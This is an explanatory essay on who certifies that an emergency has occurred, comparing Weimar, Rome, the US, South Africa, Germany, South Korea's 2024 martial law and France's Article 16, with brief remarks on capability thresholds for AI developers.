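# Who certifies that an emergency has occurred: health, constitutional and AI triggers compared

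## What does it mean to certify an emergency?

Many laws, treaties and contracts contain emergency clauses, which grant powers or impose duties only if a stated condition occurs. Somebody then has to say that it has occurred. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution is a well-known example. If public safety and order were "seriously disturbed or endangered", the President of the Reich could take the measures necessary to restore them, call in the army and suspend seven listed rights, including freedom of expression and assembly. The president himself judged whether the condition was met. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), calls the article's history the most conspicuous case of emergency power becoming a stepping stone to permanent absolutism.

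The condition in such a clause is the trigger. The certifier is the person or body whose finding settles, in law or in practice, that the trigger has been met, and the power-holder is whoever may act once that finding exists. Under Article 48 the president was both. This is self-certification, in which the party that gains or loses by the finding also makes it. The German parliament, the Reichstag, had a role only afterwards. The president had to inform it of his measures immediately and revoke them if it demanded this. Confirmation is a second body's later decision to uphold or end a declaration already in force. It is a weak check if the first body can get rid of the second, as the German president could by dissolving the Reichstag. In his introduction to the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, William Quirk treats the combination of emergency and dissolution powers as a fatal drafting mistake,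 although he adds that Weimar did not fail because of a drafting error.

### Four acts that are easy to run together

Responding to an emergency involves at least four steps. People detect the emergency when someone notices the evidence. They certify it when someone with standing declares that the trigger has been met. They then act, using the powers or carrying out the duties that the declaration activates. Finally, they end the emergency by finding that the condition no longer holds.

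Legal writers have long distinguished some of these steps. In his introduction to *Political Theology* (1922), by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, the translator George Schwab lists three questions that Schmitt asked of any constitution: which authority may decide that an exceptional situation exists (certifying), which may choose the measures (acting), and which may decide that order has returned (ending). The list omits detection, perhaps because a riot or an invasion is hard to miss. A new virus is easier to miss, and so is a dangerous ability in an AI system that only its developer has tested.

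The separation matters because a response can be late for four different reasons: nobody saw the evidence, somebody saw it but did not pass it on, the certifier had it but hesitated, or the certifier declared the emergency promptly but the power-holder did not act. Better monitoring fixes the first problem but not the third. Changing the certifier may help with the third but will not help with the fourth.

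Certifying an emergency includes deciding when it has ended, so rules should specify who makes that decision as carefully as they specify who may declare the emergency. Rossiter observes that a national emergency is far harder to end than to declare, and he wants someone other than the power-holder to make the decision to end one, as well as the decision to declare one.

### Fact, judgement and policy

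A finding that an emergency exists usually combines a fact, a judgement and a policy decision. In a disease outbreak, the number of confirmed cases is a fact. A laboratory can get it wrong, but a second laboratory can check. When the World Health Organization (WHO) considers raising an international alarm, it must also judge whether the outbreak is "extraordinary". Two people who accept every number can still disagree about that, because they have different ideas of what is ordinary. Whether an alarm is worth raising is a question of policy. It may bring money and staff, but it may also lead other countries to shut their borders to the place that reported the outbreak honestly.

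Certifying an emergency involves a policy judgment even when the rule does not mention one, because declarations have effects of their own. Rossiter identifies three effects of declaring a national emergency in the United States of his day. A declaration made all the president's statutory emergency powers available, lent moral backing to whatever he did on his constitutional authority alone, and made the public more willing to accept unusual measures. Rossiter concludes that a declaration is a major statement of national policy, and that Congress should therefore have a larger part in it.

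The mix of fact, judgement and policy in a trigger largely determines what kind of body should make the finding. If the trigger is nearly all fact (a river above a certain height, a price below a certain level), an instrument and a formula may be enough, and a committee would only add delay and expose the finding to pressure. If it calls for judgement, the certifier needs experts who give reasons, so that cases can be compared. If a large share of it is policy, there is a good case for giving the decision to someone voters can remove.

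AI triggers have the same three layers. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. The model's test result, say 70 of 100 problems solved, is a fact. Concluding that this result amounts to real help for a novice trying to build a weapon is a contestable judgement. Deciding that the danger justifies holding back a product is policy. An engineer who signs off on all three in one document is therefore also answering two questions that engineering alone cannot settle.

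One remedy is for a technical body to publish the facts and a political body to decide whether to declare an emergency. This helps, but someone still has to judge how serious the facts are, and whoever does so holds much of the power. For example, a technical panel leaves the decision open if it reports "70 out of 100", but nearly makes the decision itself if it reports "dangerous".

### Why it matters who certifies

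An emergency clause is a kind of precommitment. In calm times, people agree to a power they would normally refuse, on the understanding that it will apply only if a certain event occurs. In practice, the power takes effect when someone declares that the event has occurred. If the power-holder alone makes that declaration and nobody can overturn it, they can use the power whenever they choose to make the declaration. The wording of the condition still constrains them somewhat, since a plainly false declaration may lose them an election or damage their reputation. But the condition gives very little protection to the people who relied on it when they agreed to the clause.

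Self-certification can bias the decision towards declaring an emergency or against it. A president who gains powers from a declaration is tempted to declare too readily, which tends to produce false alarms, or declarations made when the condition was not met. Missed alarms are more likely when a company must stop selling something once a threshold is crossed, because the company is tempted to overlook the crossing. The literature on constitutional emergencies deals almost entirely with the first temptation, so its lessons need some adjusting before anyone applies them to triggers that impose duties.

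The oldest well-documented attempt to deal with the problem is the Roman dictatorship. In the Roman Republic, two consuls, elected for a year, shared executive power and could veto each other. The veto was a safeguard in ordinary times but led to paralysis in a crisis. On Rossiter's account, when the Senate was convinced that the Republic was in grave danger and that the ordinary magistrates could not cope, it proposed that the consuls appoint a dictator. The consuls could also propose this themselves, but they needed the Senate's approval. A consul then named the dictator, following a religious ritual that only he could perform. He could not name himself, and neither his colleague nor the tribunes (officials who could normally block a magistrate's act) could veto his choice. The dictator was nearly always someone not then in office. Rossiter finds only four or five cases in which a sitting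 consul or praetor, the next magistrate in rank, was appointed. An assembly then passed a formal law that conferred the dictator's authority and stated his task.

The Roman Senate called for a dictator, a consul chose him and a third man held the power. This is an early several-key rule, meaning that two or more bodies must agree before the trigger counts as met. Rossiter estimates that the whole procedure took only two or three days. He counts about ninety dictatorships in three hundred years, some fifty of them for war. Mark B. Wilson's *Dictator*, a recent history of the office, divides each dictatorship into finer stages, beginning with the need, the call and the choice and ending with the renunciation of power.

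A Roman consul could also block the appointment of a dictator by refusing to act, as happened in 133 BC, when senators wanted to move against the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus. Whether this was a missed emergency or a false alarm avoided depends on one's view of Gracchus.

Rossiter's rule, drawn from this practice, is that the people who will wield emergency power should never decide when it begins. He admits that modern states have often broken it. Lincoln in effect appointed himself at the start of the American Civil War, and Rossiter thinks he had no alternative. He also recognises that a legislature's decision can be a formality, because an executive with a disciplined majority will get the answer it wants. For the United States, he proposes a compromise in which the president could declare an emergency provisionally, but Congress would have the final say and its rules would force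 an immediate vote. Yet he also wants to leave the president's inherent emergency powers intact, which is hard to reconcile with "never". The rule is probably best read as a strong presumption that gives way when waiting for the proper certifier would itself be a disaster.

I think the Roman example supports less than its admirers, from Machiavelli onwards, have claimed. The Senate was hardly neutral. Rossiter regards the dictatorships for putting down internal unrest as a weapon of the patricians, the ruling class, against the plebeians, though more recent historians dispute this and point out that in the traditional accounts those dictators tended to side with the protesters. Some historians also doubt that the Senate's advice was strictly required, or that the six-month limit on the office was as firm as Rossiter believed. More importantly, *Roman Dictatorship*, by the legal theorist Lukas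 van den Berge, draws on the work of the historian Marc de Wilde to argue that the restraints on the dictator were informal, resting on custom and reputation. After more than a century in which nobody had used the office, Sulla had himself made dictator in 82 BC, and Caesar later did so four times, the last time for life. Both men had loyal armies, so separating the certifier from the power-holder did not stop them from controlling both.

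### Schmitt's objection

Carl Schmitt, who published *Political Theology* during the Weimar years and sided with the Nazis after 1933, thought the effort to control emergencies with rules was based on a mistake. His book opens: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He uses "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the state suspends its entire legal order to meet it.

Schmitt argues that a constitution can at most name who may act in an emergency, which is a narrower claim than the one some readers attribute to him, that no rule can fix in advance who decides. A constitution cannot describe the emergency beforehand, because nobody can foresee its details, and it cannot list what will be needed to end it. General rules presuppose a normal situation, so they can never establish on their own that the situation is no longer normal. That finding will also vary with who makes it, since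 a military bureaucracy, a self-governing town of merchants and a radical party will each have different ideas of public order and what threatens it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he goes further and holds that the law need not name the decider at all, because what matters is who can in fact suspend the law and make the suspension effective.

He also argues against splitting the decision, drawing on the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin. Bodin reasoned that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before setting laws aside in an emergency, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people, which he thought absurd.

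There are several replies to Schmitt. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some legal norms set out what people must do, while others determine who has the authority to decide. The second kind can give every question a final decider, who may sometimes be wrong, without making anyone sovereign in Schmitt's sense. The law can also set conditions for declaring an emergency and limit the means of fighting it. In many present-day democracies, nobody seems able to suspend all law. Those countries may be badly prepared for the very worst case, but it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order.

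Roman practice is evidence against Bodin's view. Schmitt's sovereign decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it. In Rome, different people made these two decisions for about three centuries, and the Republic survived its war with Hannibal during that time.

Schmitt himself says that not every police measure or emergency decree is an exception. Nearly all the triggers in actual laws and contracts activate a listed set of powers and leave everything else in force. Nomi Lazar (2009), in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, calls the contrast between norm and exception a common but blunt tool for thinking about crisis government. It is very blunt when applied to triggers as limited as those for a flood fund or a capability threshold.

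Part of Schmitt's claim is still useful. However carefully drafters word a trigger, it will leave some judgement to the certifier, whose character will shape that judgement. That is a reason to spend at least as much effort on choosing the certifier as on refining the definition.

### Independence, speed and expertise

People who design bodies that certify emergencies usually want them to be independent, fast and expert. A body can easily claim these qualities, so each needs a definition that an outsider could check.

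A certifier's independence depends on four things: who appoints it, and whether the power-holder has a say; who can remove it, and whether they can do so because they dislike a finding; who pays for it, and whether they can cut its funding; and whether it gains or loses by either answer. The Reichstag was not secure against removal, since the president whose measures it reviewed could dissolve it. The Roman Senate was more secure, but it had a stake in the outcome, at least when the emergency was a conflict between classes. Such a stake needs the most attention because it can remain even when appointment, removal and funding are perfectly arranged. An expert with a fixed term and a guaranteed budget may still hope for a job with the company whose product is under examination.

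Speed is the time from the first evidence to the finding, so both need a date. Rossiter's two or three days for Rome start from the decision to seek a dictator, which leaves out the time it took for bad news to arrive and for the Senate to take it seriously. A body can look very quick if the clock starts when it convenes. Recording when the evidence reached the certifier also shows whether the delay lay in detection or in deliberation. Rossiter's scheme of a provisional declaration followed by a vote is one way to act faster and still get a second opinion, but it means some days or weeks under a declaration that may turn out to be wrong.

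To have enough expertise, a certifier must be able both to obtain the evidence and to interpret it. Obtaining it depends partly on whether the certifier has the legal right to demand records, visit sites and run its own tests, or must rely on what the interested party chooses to hand over. Interpreting it depends on staff and methods, and a fair test is whether the certifier could repeat the key measurement and catch an error in it.

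These qualities conflict. The people closest to the evidence see it first and understand it best, but they often have the most to lose from an honest finding. Outsiders have less at stake but need time to catch up.

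## Who may declare an emergency under national constitutions?

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. France introduced the first modern ones in 1795, and Spain and the new Latin American republics soon copied them. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), codes the provisions of 351 constitutions, many of them no longer in force. It finds that in 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency in 129 of the 159 countries with usable data (81 per cent), up from 22 of 37 (59 per cent) in 1950. The share rose largely because most colonies that became independent in the 1950s and 1960s gave the power to their head of state. About a tenth of countries leave the decision to the whole cabinet. Legislatures seldom have this power. The political scientist Linda Camp Keith, whose figures Bjørnskov and Voigt use,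 found that the share of countries explicitly giving it to their legislature was 4.2 per cent in 1979 and 10 per cent in 2010.

Confirmation is more common. In 1950, 44 per cent of emergency constitutions required somebody other than the declarer to approve the declaration, and by 2017 the share was 56 per cent. The approving body is usually one or both chambers of the legislature. In 14 per cent of cases it is the government or cabinet, which is hardly independent when a president or prime minister has made the declaration, so the 56 per cent figure slightly overstates how often an outside body must approve.

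In most countries the executive declares an emergency, but the legislature's power over that declaration varies. In the United States, Congress may end an emergency, while in South Africa an emergency continues only if the National Assembly votes to extend it. Germany is one of the few countries where the legislature itself makes the declaration.

### The United States: Congress may end what the president declares

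The US Constitution contains little about emergencies, so the main rules are in a statute, the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that four old declarations, the earliest from 1933, were still in force and gave the president access to about 470 emergency provisions. According to *Senate Report 118-316*, the Act was meant to check executive emergency powers.

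Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president proclaims a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress and names the statutes he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by giving notice, and the number of renewals is not limited.

Congress originally had a strong check because it could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. A declaration would also trigger fast-track procedures letting any member of either chamber bring such a resolution to the floor, according to *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, testimony from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

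The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) removed Congress's power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives overruled the judge under a statute that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held the House's vote unconstitutional because a measure that changes people's legal rights or duties must pass both chambers and go to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency does not go to the president, so it failed the same test. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985, and under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies* provisions an emergency now ends only if the president proclaims its end or a joint resolution, which the president can veto, becomes law.

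If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Before this change, it took 218 and 51. A president who can count on 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going indefinitely.

In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency on the Mexican border to obtain money for a wall after Congress had refused him most of it. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Under the 1976 rules those votes would have ended the emergency, but by 2019 the president could veto the resolution. Trump did so, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution, having already announced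 that he would let the emergency lapse the following month.

The fast-track procedure has also proved weaker than it looks. The Act provides for both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) notes that both chambers appear to read this as allowing a vote if a member introduces a resolution, but not requiring one. Committees have 15 calendar days to report such a resolution, and the service's 2025 edition explains that the procedure is meant to let a simple majority reach a final vote. In March 2025, however, the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. This stopped the clock and kept members from forcing a vote, so a majority that supports the president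 can evidently suspend the procedure.

### South Africa: the declaration dies unless the Assembly renews it

South Africa's rules date from the end of apartheid, whose governments had ruled for years under states of emergency. Section 37 of the constitution, *States of emergency* (1996), sets two conditions for declaring one. War, invasion, general insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the declaration must be necessary to restore peace and order. A flood that kills thousands but leaves the country calm might therefore meet only the first condition.

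In South Africa, the president declares an emergency by proclamation under a 1997 Act of Parliament. The declaration cannot apply retroactively. The government's bill for that Act required the president to put the proclamation before the National Assembly, the elected lower house, as soon as possible, and let the Assembly disapprove the president's emergency regulations.

Under the Constitution of South Africa, an emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it, for no more than three months at a time. The *States of emergency* section of the constitution's *Bill of Rights* requires a majority of all members for the first extension and 60 per cent for every later one, which in a chamber of 400 means 201 votes and then 240. It also requires a public debate before each vote. Any competent court may rule on whether the declaration is valid. In war, a "state of national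 defence" lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days, and the president must summon Parliament if it is not sitting.

If the legislature does nothing, a South African emergency ends on day 21, whereas a US emergency continues for as long as the president renews it. This is the main difference between the two systems. A president with the support of 45 per cent of the legislature would be able to keep an emergency in force in the United States but not in South Africa.

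The 60 per cent rule has been a weaker protection in practice than on paper. It makes the government seek votes from other parties only if the governing party has fewer than 240 seats, and the African National Congress held more than that from 1994 until the 2019 election. The government can also respond to a crisis under a law that doesn't require the Assembly's approval. In March 2020 the South African government responded to Covid-19 with a "national state of disaster" under the Disaster Management Act, which allows a minister to declare a disaster and extend it month by month without a vote in the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted just over two years, and the government never declared a state of emergency under section 37 in that time.

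### Germany: the legislature declares, with a substitute in reserve

The Weimar president decided for himself whether an emergency existed. West Germany's postwar constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), gives that decision to parliament in the case of war. Under rules added in 1968, parliament determines whether there is a "state of defence", which means that an armed force is attacking German territory or is about to.

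Under Article 115a, the government must apply for the finding. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, must then vote for it by two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members. The Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states sit, must consent, and the Federal President publishes the result. This is a several-key rule, since the main power-holder cannot make the finding itself. Once the state of defence is in force, command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor, and nobody can dissolve the Bundestag. An ordinary majority in the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can end the state of defence at any time. The state of defence is therefore easier to end than to begin, the reverse of what Rossiter observed in the United States.

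A parliament under bombardment may not be able to meet. Under Article 115a of Germany's Basic Law, if the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot assemble in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee decides in its place, again by a two-thirds majority. The committee has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength and 16 from the Bundesrat. The 32 Bundestag members cannot be ministers. The committee exists in peacetime, so nobody has to choose its members during a crisis.

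If an attack is under way and even the committee cannot act at once, the law treats the finding as made and published at the moment the attack began. The Federal President announces that moment as soon as circumstances allow. The threat of an attack still needs a vote, presumably because the drafters thought that anyone could see an actual attack, while an imminent one is a matter of judgement and easy to invent. Even in an actual attack, some official would have to decide, probably alone, that it was large enough to count and that both bodies were unable to act. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so there is no record of how these clauses work in practice.

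### Rising majorities, and whether legislators will use them

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) sorts emergency powers into two models. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution provides for special powers and names who may activate them. Rome separated those who declared an emergency from the person who held the powers, but modern versions often do not. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, for example, the president himself decides when to assume emergency powers. In the legislative model, parliament responds to a crisis by passing an ordinary statute that temporarily gives the executive extra powers. Parliament then monitors their use, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend the powers.

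Ferejohn and Pasquino observe that established democracies have largely given up the constitutional route since the Second World War and now rely on legislation. This keeps parliament involved, but a temporary power in an ordinary statute can easily become permanent. The US National Emergencies Act fits neither model well. The president's powers come from statutes, as in the legislative model, but Congress granted them in advance, and he alone decides when they apply.

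The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman took South Africa's rule further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week or two at most after a major terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two months. Another two months would require 60 per cent, the next two 70 per cent, and every extension after that 80 per cent. By the seventh month, just over a fifth of the members could end the emergency by voting against an extension. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the government's conduct, so that members with a reason to look for abuses would have the information to find them.

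Critics reply that legislators tend to support the executive in a crisis, so a vote adds little. Three days after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress authorised military force by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Any voting threshold short of unanimity would have been met. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two law professors who favour strong executive power in emergencies, add that legislators have good reason to defer, since the executive has the information and can act quickly.

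Ackerman expects the first vote to be easy to win. His scheme raises the threshold for later votes because he expects fear to fade and dissent to become safer. The emergency lapses by default, so the government has to find the votes each time. France offers a test of that expectation. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly extended a statutory state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended it five more times, until November 2017, and then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. New attacks, including the one in Nice in July 2016, kept the fear alive. Rising thresholds probably work better after a single shock than during a series of them, which is a serious limitation for a proposal about terrorism. They could also let a fifth of the legislature end emergency powers while the threat was still real, or demand concessions for extending them.

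### Do the rules predict what governments do?

Bjørnskov and Voigt have tested for years whether these designs matter. Their main tool is an Index of Emergency Powers, which scores six features of a constitution from 0 (tight limits on the executive) to 1 (no limits) and averages them. Three features affect how easy it is to declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it, and how many kinds of event qualify. The other three are whether the executive can use the emergency to dissolve the legislature, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property.

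The average score has risen since 1950, even though ordinary constitutional rules have moved towards a stricter separation of powers. Democracies and autocracies have the same average, 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt also group their 351 constitutions into six families by similarity, but a family's name can be a poor guide to the constitutions in it. Hungary's 2011 constitution is in the "strong legislature" family, beside West Germany's, yet its score of 0.71 is among the highest they report. When Hungary adopted it, the governing parties held two thirds of the seats, so they could have won even a two-thirds vote in parliament without support from other parties.

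Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that an easier procedure leads to more declarations for natural disasters but not for political turmoil. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and countries whose constitutions had no emergency provisions did so significantly more often than the rest. The result for turmoil is discouraging because self-interested declarations are most likely during riots and rebellions, which is also when the drafters most wanted a check. A government that feels threatened may be willing to accept whatever political consequences the procedure imposes.

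Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, measured abuse of emergency powers indirectly, by the number of people killed in natural disasters. If governments use these powers to save lives, countries that grant more of them should have fewer deaths from disasters of similar size. The study covers up to 1,511 country-years from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and controls for the number of people affected, income, population, type of government and region. Deaths were higher in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers. In a regression on the logarithm of deaths, the coefficient on the half of the index that measures powers is 0.807, so an increase of one standard deviation (0.183) is associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. The half that measures ease of declaring an emergency had no significant effect.

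Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation for the extra deaths is that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power. If misuse of emergency powers caused these deaths, the effect should be stronger where a government had declared an emergency, but they found no significant difference. Constitutions that grant sweeping powers may instead be more common in countries that handle disasters badly for other reasons.

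When the six features were analysed separately, neither who declares an emergency nor who approves the declaration had a significant effect on deaths in the full sample. The number of qualifying events and the power to suspend rights both did. This measure therefore provides no evidence that the choice of certifier matters, but it is a crude one, since few governments need another body to confirm that an earthquake has happened.

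*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules, and the working version links more unlawful emergencies to political turmoil than to natural disasters. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. Part of this apparent case against extra checks may be an effect of the measurement. A president who needs nobody's approval cannot break an approval rule, so stricter constitutions give governments more ways to act unlawfully.

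The same caution applies to the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the usual pattern, and in countries with a better rule of law. More permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk, but a measurement effect cannot explain that finding, because loose rules are harder to break.

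*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. It is uncertain whether the emergencies caused the erosion, since a coup attempt or an insurgency can lead to both the declaration and the decline.

Nearly all the work on constitutional design comes from one pair of researchers and one index of written rules, so it would be unwise to put much weight on any single coefficient. The cases they collect may be more useful. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) report in *This time is different?* that 99 governments had declared an emergency over Covid-19 by 10 May 2020. Others avoided the procedure. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees instead, and India imposed a national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. Serbia's constitution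 required parliament to confirm the emergency. The government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before declaring it, then argued that parliament could not meet.

### South Korea, December 2024

In South Korea the president tried to use force to stop the legislature from meeting. Article 77 of the constitution lets the president declare martial law in "time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency", if he needs troops for military reasons or to maintain public order. He must notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all its members, 151 of 300, asks him to lift martial law, he must comply and cannot veto the request. He has had no power to dissolve the Assembly since 1987.

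President Yoon Suk Yeol had been at odds with the Assembly since he took office in 2022. Opposition parties, which held 192 seats after the April 2024 election, had repeatedly moved to impeach his officials and were cutting his budget. On the evening of 3 December 2024 he called some of his ministers to a meeting that lasted about five minutes. At about 10.27 pm he declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition of paralysing the state and promised to wipe out "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. There was no war, fighting or rioting in the country.

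Police began closing the gates of the Assembly about twenty minutes later. They let members in for a while soon after 11 pm, then shut everyone out again at around 11.35. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the perimeter fence. So did the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, who broadcast his climb live and urged people to come to the building, and thousands did. Meanwhile, Yoon's martial-law commander issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, and putting the media under military control.

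Helicopters carrying special forces landed in the Assembly grounds shortly before midnight. Around 12.30 am, soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Staff had piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had telephoned the special forces commander, told him that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet, and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The commander did not carry out the order.

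Woo opened the session at about 12.50 am. Some members shouted at him to hold the vote immediately, but he waited for the text of the motion to reach the system because he did not want to give Yoon a procedural flaw to exploit. At about 1 am all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's People Power Party, voted to demand the lifting of martial law. The troops started to leave soon afterwards. Yoon said nothing for more than three hours, then announced at about 4.30 am that he would comply. The cabinet approved the lifting a few minutes later, ending six hours of martial law.

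The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and on 4 April 2025 the eight justices of the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. His lawyers had argued that only the president could judge whether an emergency existed. The Court accepted that he had some discretion but required a crisis serious enough to justify his judgement objectively, and found none. It held that the impeachment motions and the budget dispute were political conflicts he could have handled by ordinary constitutional means, and that the budget cuts had not yet passed the full Assembly. He also claimed to suspect election fraud, but the Court held that suspicion alone did not amount to a crisis. Yoon said he had intended martial law as a "warning" to the opposition and an appeal to the public, but Article 77 does not allow it for those purposes. The Court also found serious procedural breaches. The ministers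 had not properly deliberated, nobody had countersigned the declaration, and Yoon had not notified the Assembly.

The Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, and did not treat it as proof that the system had worked. If the troops had been more determined or had landed half an hour earlier, the Assembly might not have had a quorum. South Korea has no equivalent of Germany's Joint Committee to act if the Assembly cannot meet.

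The check also depended on a low voting threshold. The 190 votes exceeded the 151 required but were ten short of two thirds of the membership. Impeachment required two thirds, and Yoon's opponents took eleven days and two attempts to reach it. If he had been able to veto the demand, as a US president can, martial law might have lasted at least that long.

Party control mattered just as much. The 172 votes from outside Yoon's party were enough without any from his own. Of his party's 108 members, 90 did not vote. Some could not get in, and others had gone to party headquarters, where their floor leader had called a meeting. The case is weak evidence against the claim that legislators rally to the executive, because most of the legislators were already Yoon's opponents. If he had had a loyal majority of 151 seats, he might not have needed soldiers to block the vote.

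Finally, the members could judge his grounds for themselves. He cited their own impeachment motions and budget cuts, and they could see that there was no war. If he had claimed to have secret intelligence that North Korea was about to attack, they would have had two and a half hours to decide whether to believe him, with no way to check.

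## What can a constitutional council do once emergency powers are in use?

In South Korea, the job of checking the president's claim fell first to the legislature. France gives part of that job to the Constitutional Council, a permanent body outside parliament that mainly checks whether new laws are constitutional. Under Article 16 of the 1958 constitution, the Council advises on whether an emergency exists at the start and, since 2008, on whether it still exists. It cannot overrule the president at either point. In Colombia and Ecuador, a court automatically reviews every declaration and can annul it.

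### Article 16, step by step

A French president can use Article 16 only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a serious and immediate threat to the institutions of the Republic, the nation's independence, its territory or its ability to keep its international commitments. Second, the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities must be interrupted. A terrorist attack that killed hundreds of people but left ministers and parliament at work would meet at most the first condition.

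The president must then formally consult the prime minister, the presidents of the two chambers of parliament, and the Constitutional Council. A 1958 ordinance requires the Council to meet immediately and to publish a reasoned opinion on whether the conditions are met. The other three can give their advice privately. According to a 2008 report by the Sénat, the upper house, the president alone judges whether the conditions are met. None of the advice binds him, and no minister has to countersign his decision.

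Once he has informed the nation, the president may take whatever measures the circumstances require, including measures that would normally need an act of parliament. Their purpose must be to get the constitutional authorities working again as soon as possible. He must consult the Council about each measure, but these later opinions are secret. Parliament meets automatically, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly, the lower house, as Weimar presidents could dissolve theirs.

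Under Article 16, the president certifies the emergency himself but must seek advice first. Chevallier (1962), in *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française*, argues that the drafters intended this. Article 5 makes the president responsible for ensuring respect for the constitution, and its list of what he must protect closely matches the list of threats in Article 16. Chevallier admits that this makes the president a judge in his own case, and that the arrangement depends on his integrity.

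### The powers that outlasted the putsch

On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers with the help of some army units, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. The next day the government declared a state of emergency under ordinary legislation, and de Gaulle wrote to the Constitutional Council about Article 16. The Council replied on 23 April that the rebels were usurping the powers of the state, had detained a member of the government and the highest civil and military authorities in Algeria, and openly aimed to take power in France as a whole. It concluded that the conditions for using Article 16 were met, and de Gaulle invoked it that day.

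The threat was plain, but the second condition was more doubtful, since the government in Paris was at work and parliament opened its spring session on 25 April. The Council found that the authorities could not function "in a regular manner", a weaker test than the constitution's requirement that their regular functioning be interrupted. Chevallier points out that the Council could have kept the stricter test by finding an interruption in Algeria, and he believes it chose the wider reading on purpose.

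The putsch collapsed on 25 April, two days after de Gaulle took the powers, but he kept them until 29 September, 159 days in all. Chevallier lists sixteen general decisions from this period. They lengthened police custody from five days to fifteen, allowed the authorities to ban publications that supported subversion, and created two special military courts. Chevallier credits de Gaulle with keeping to matters connected with the putsch, but calls the length of the emergency abnormal. One possible reason it lasted so long was terrorism, which nearly killed de Gaulle. Another was the Council's wording. If a lingering terrorist threat is enough to stop the authorities from functioning "in a regular manner", the second condition can be met for as long as the threat lasts.

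De Gaulle himself wrote of a calmer situation four weeks before he gave up the powers, which is hard to reconcile with his keeping them. On 31 August he complained to his prime minister that parliament was about to meet to discuss farming. He saw no pressing national danger prompting the meeting, and he recalled that things had been much less tense in July, when the chambers suspended their work.

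In September, 72 deputies proposed a motion of censure against the government. The president of the National Assembly asked the Council whether they could do so while Article 16 was in force. The Council replied that the constitution gave it no authority to answer. The Assembly's president then ruled the motion out of order, relying on de Gaulle's statements about what parliament could do during the emergency.

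Léon Noël, who presided over the Council at the time, wrote in a 1976 book quoted in the Sénat report that keeping Article 16 in force had plainly been contrary to its letter and spirit. In the summer of 1961 the Council had no procedure for saying so in public. An account published by the Association Henri Capitant (2022) says the affair confirmed the general view that the new constitution had given the Council a minor role.

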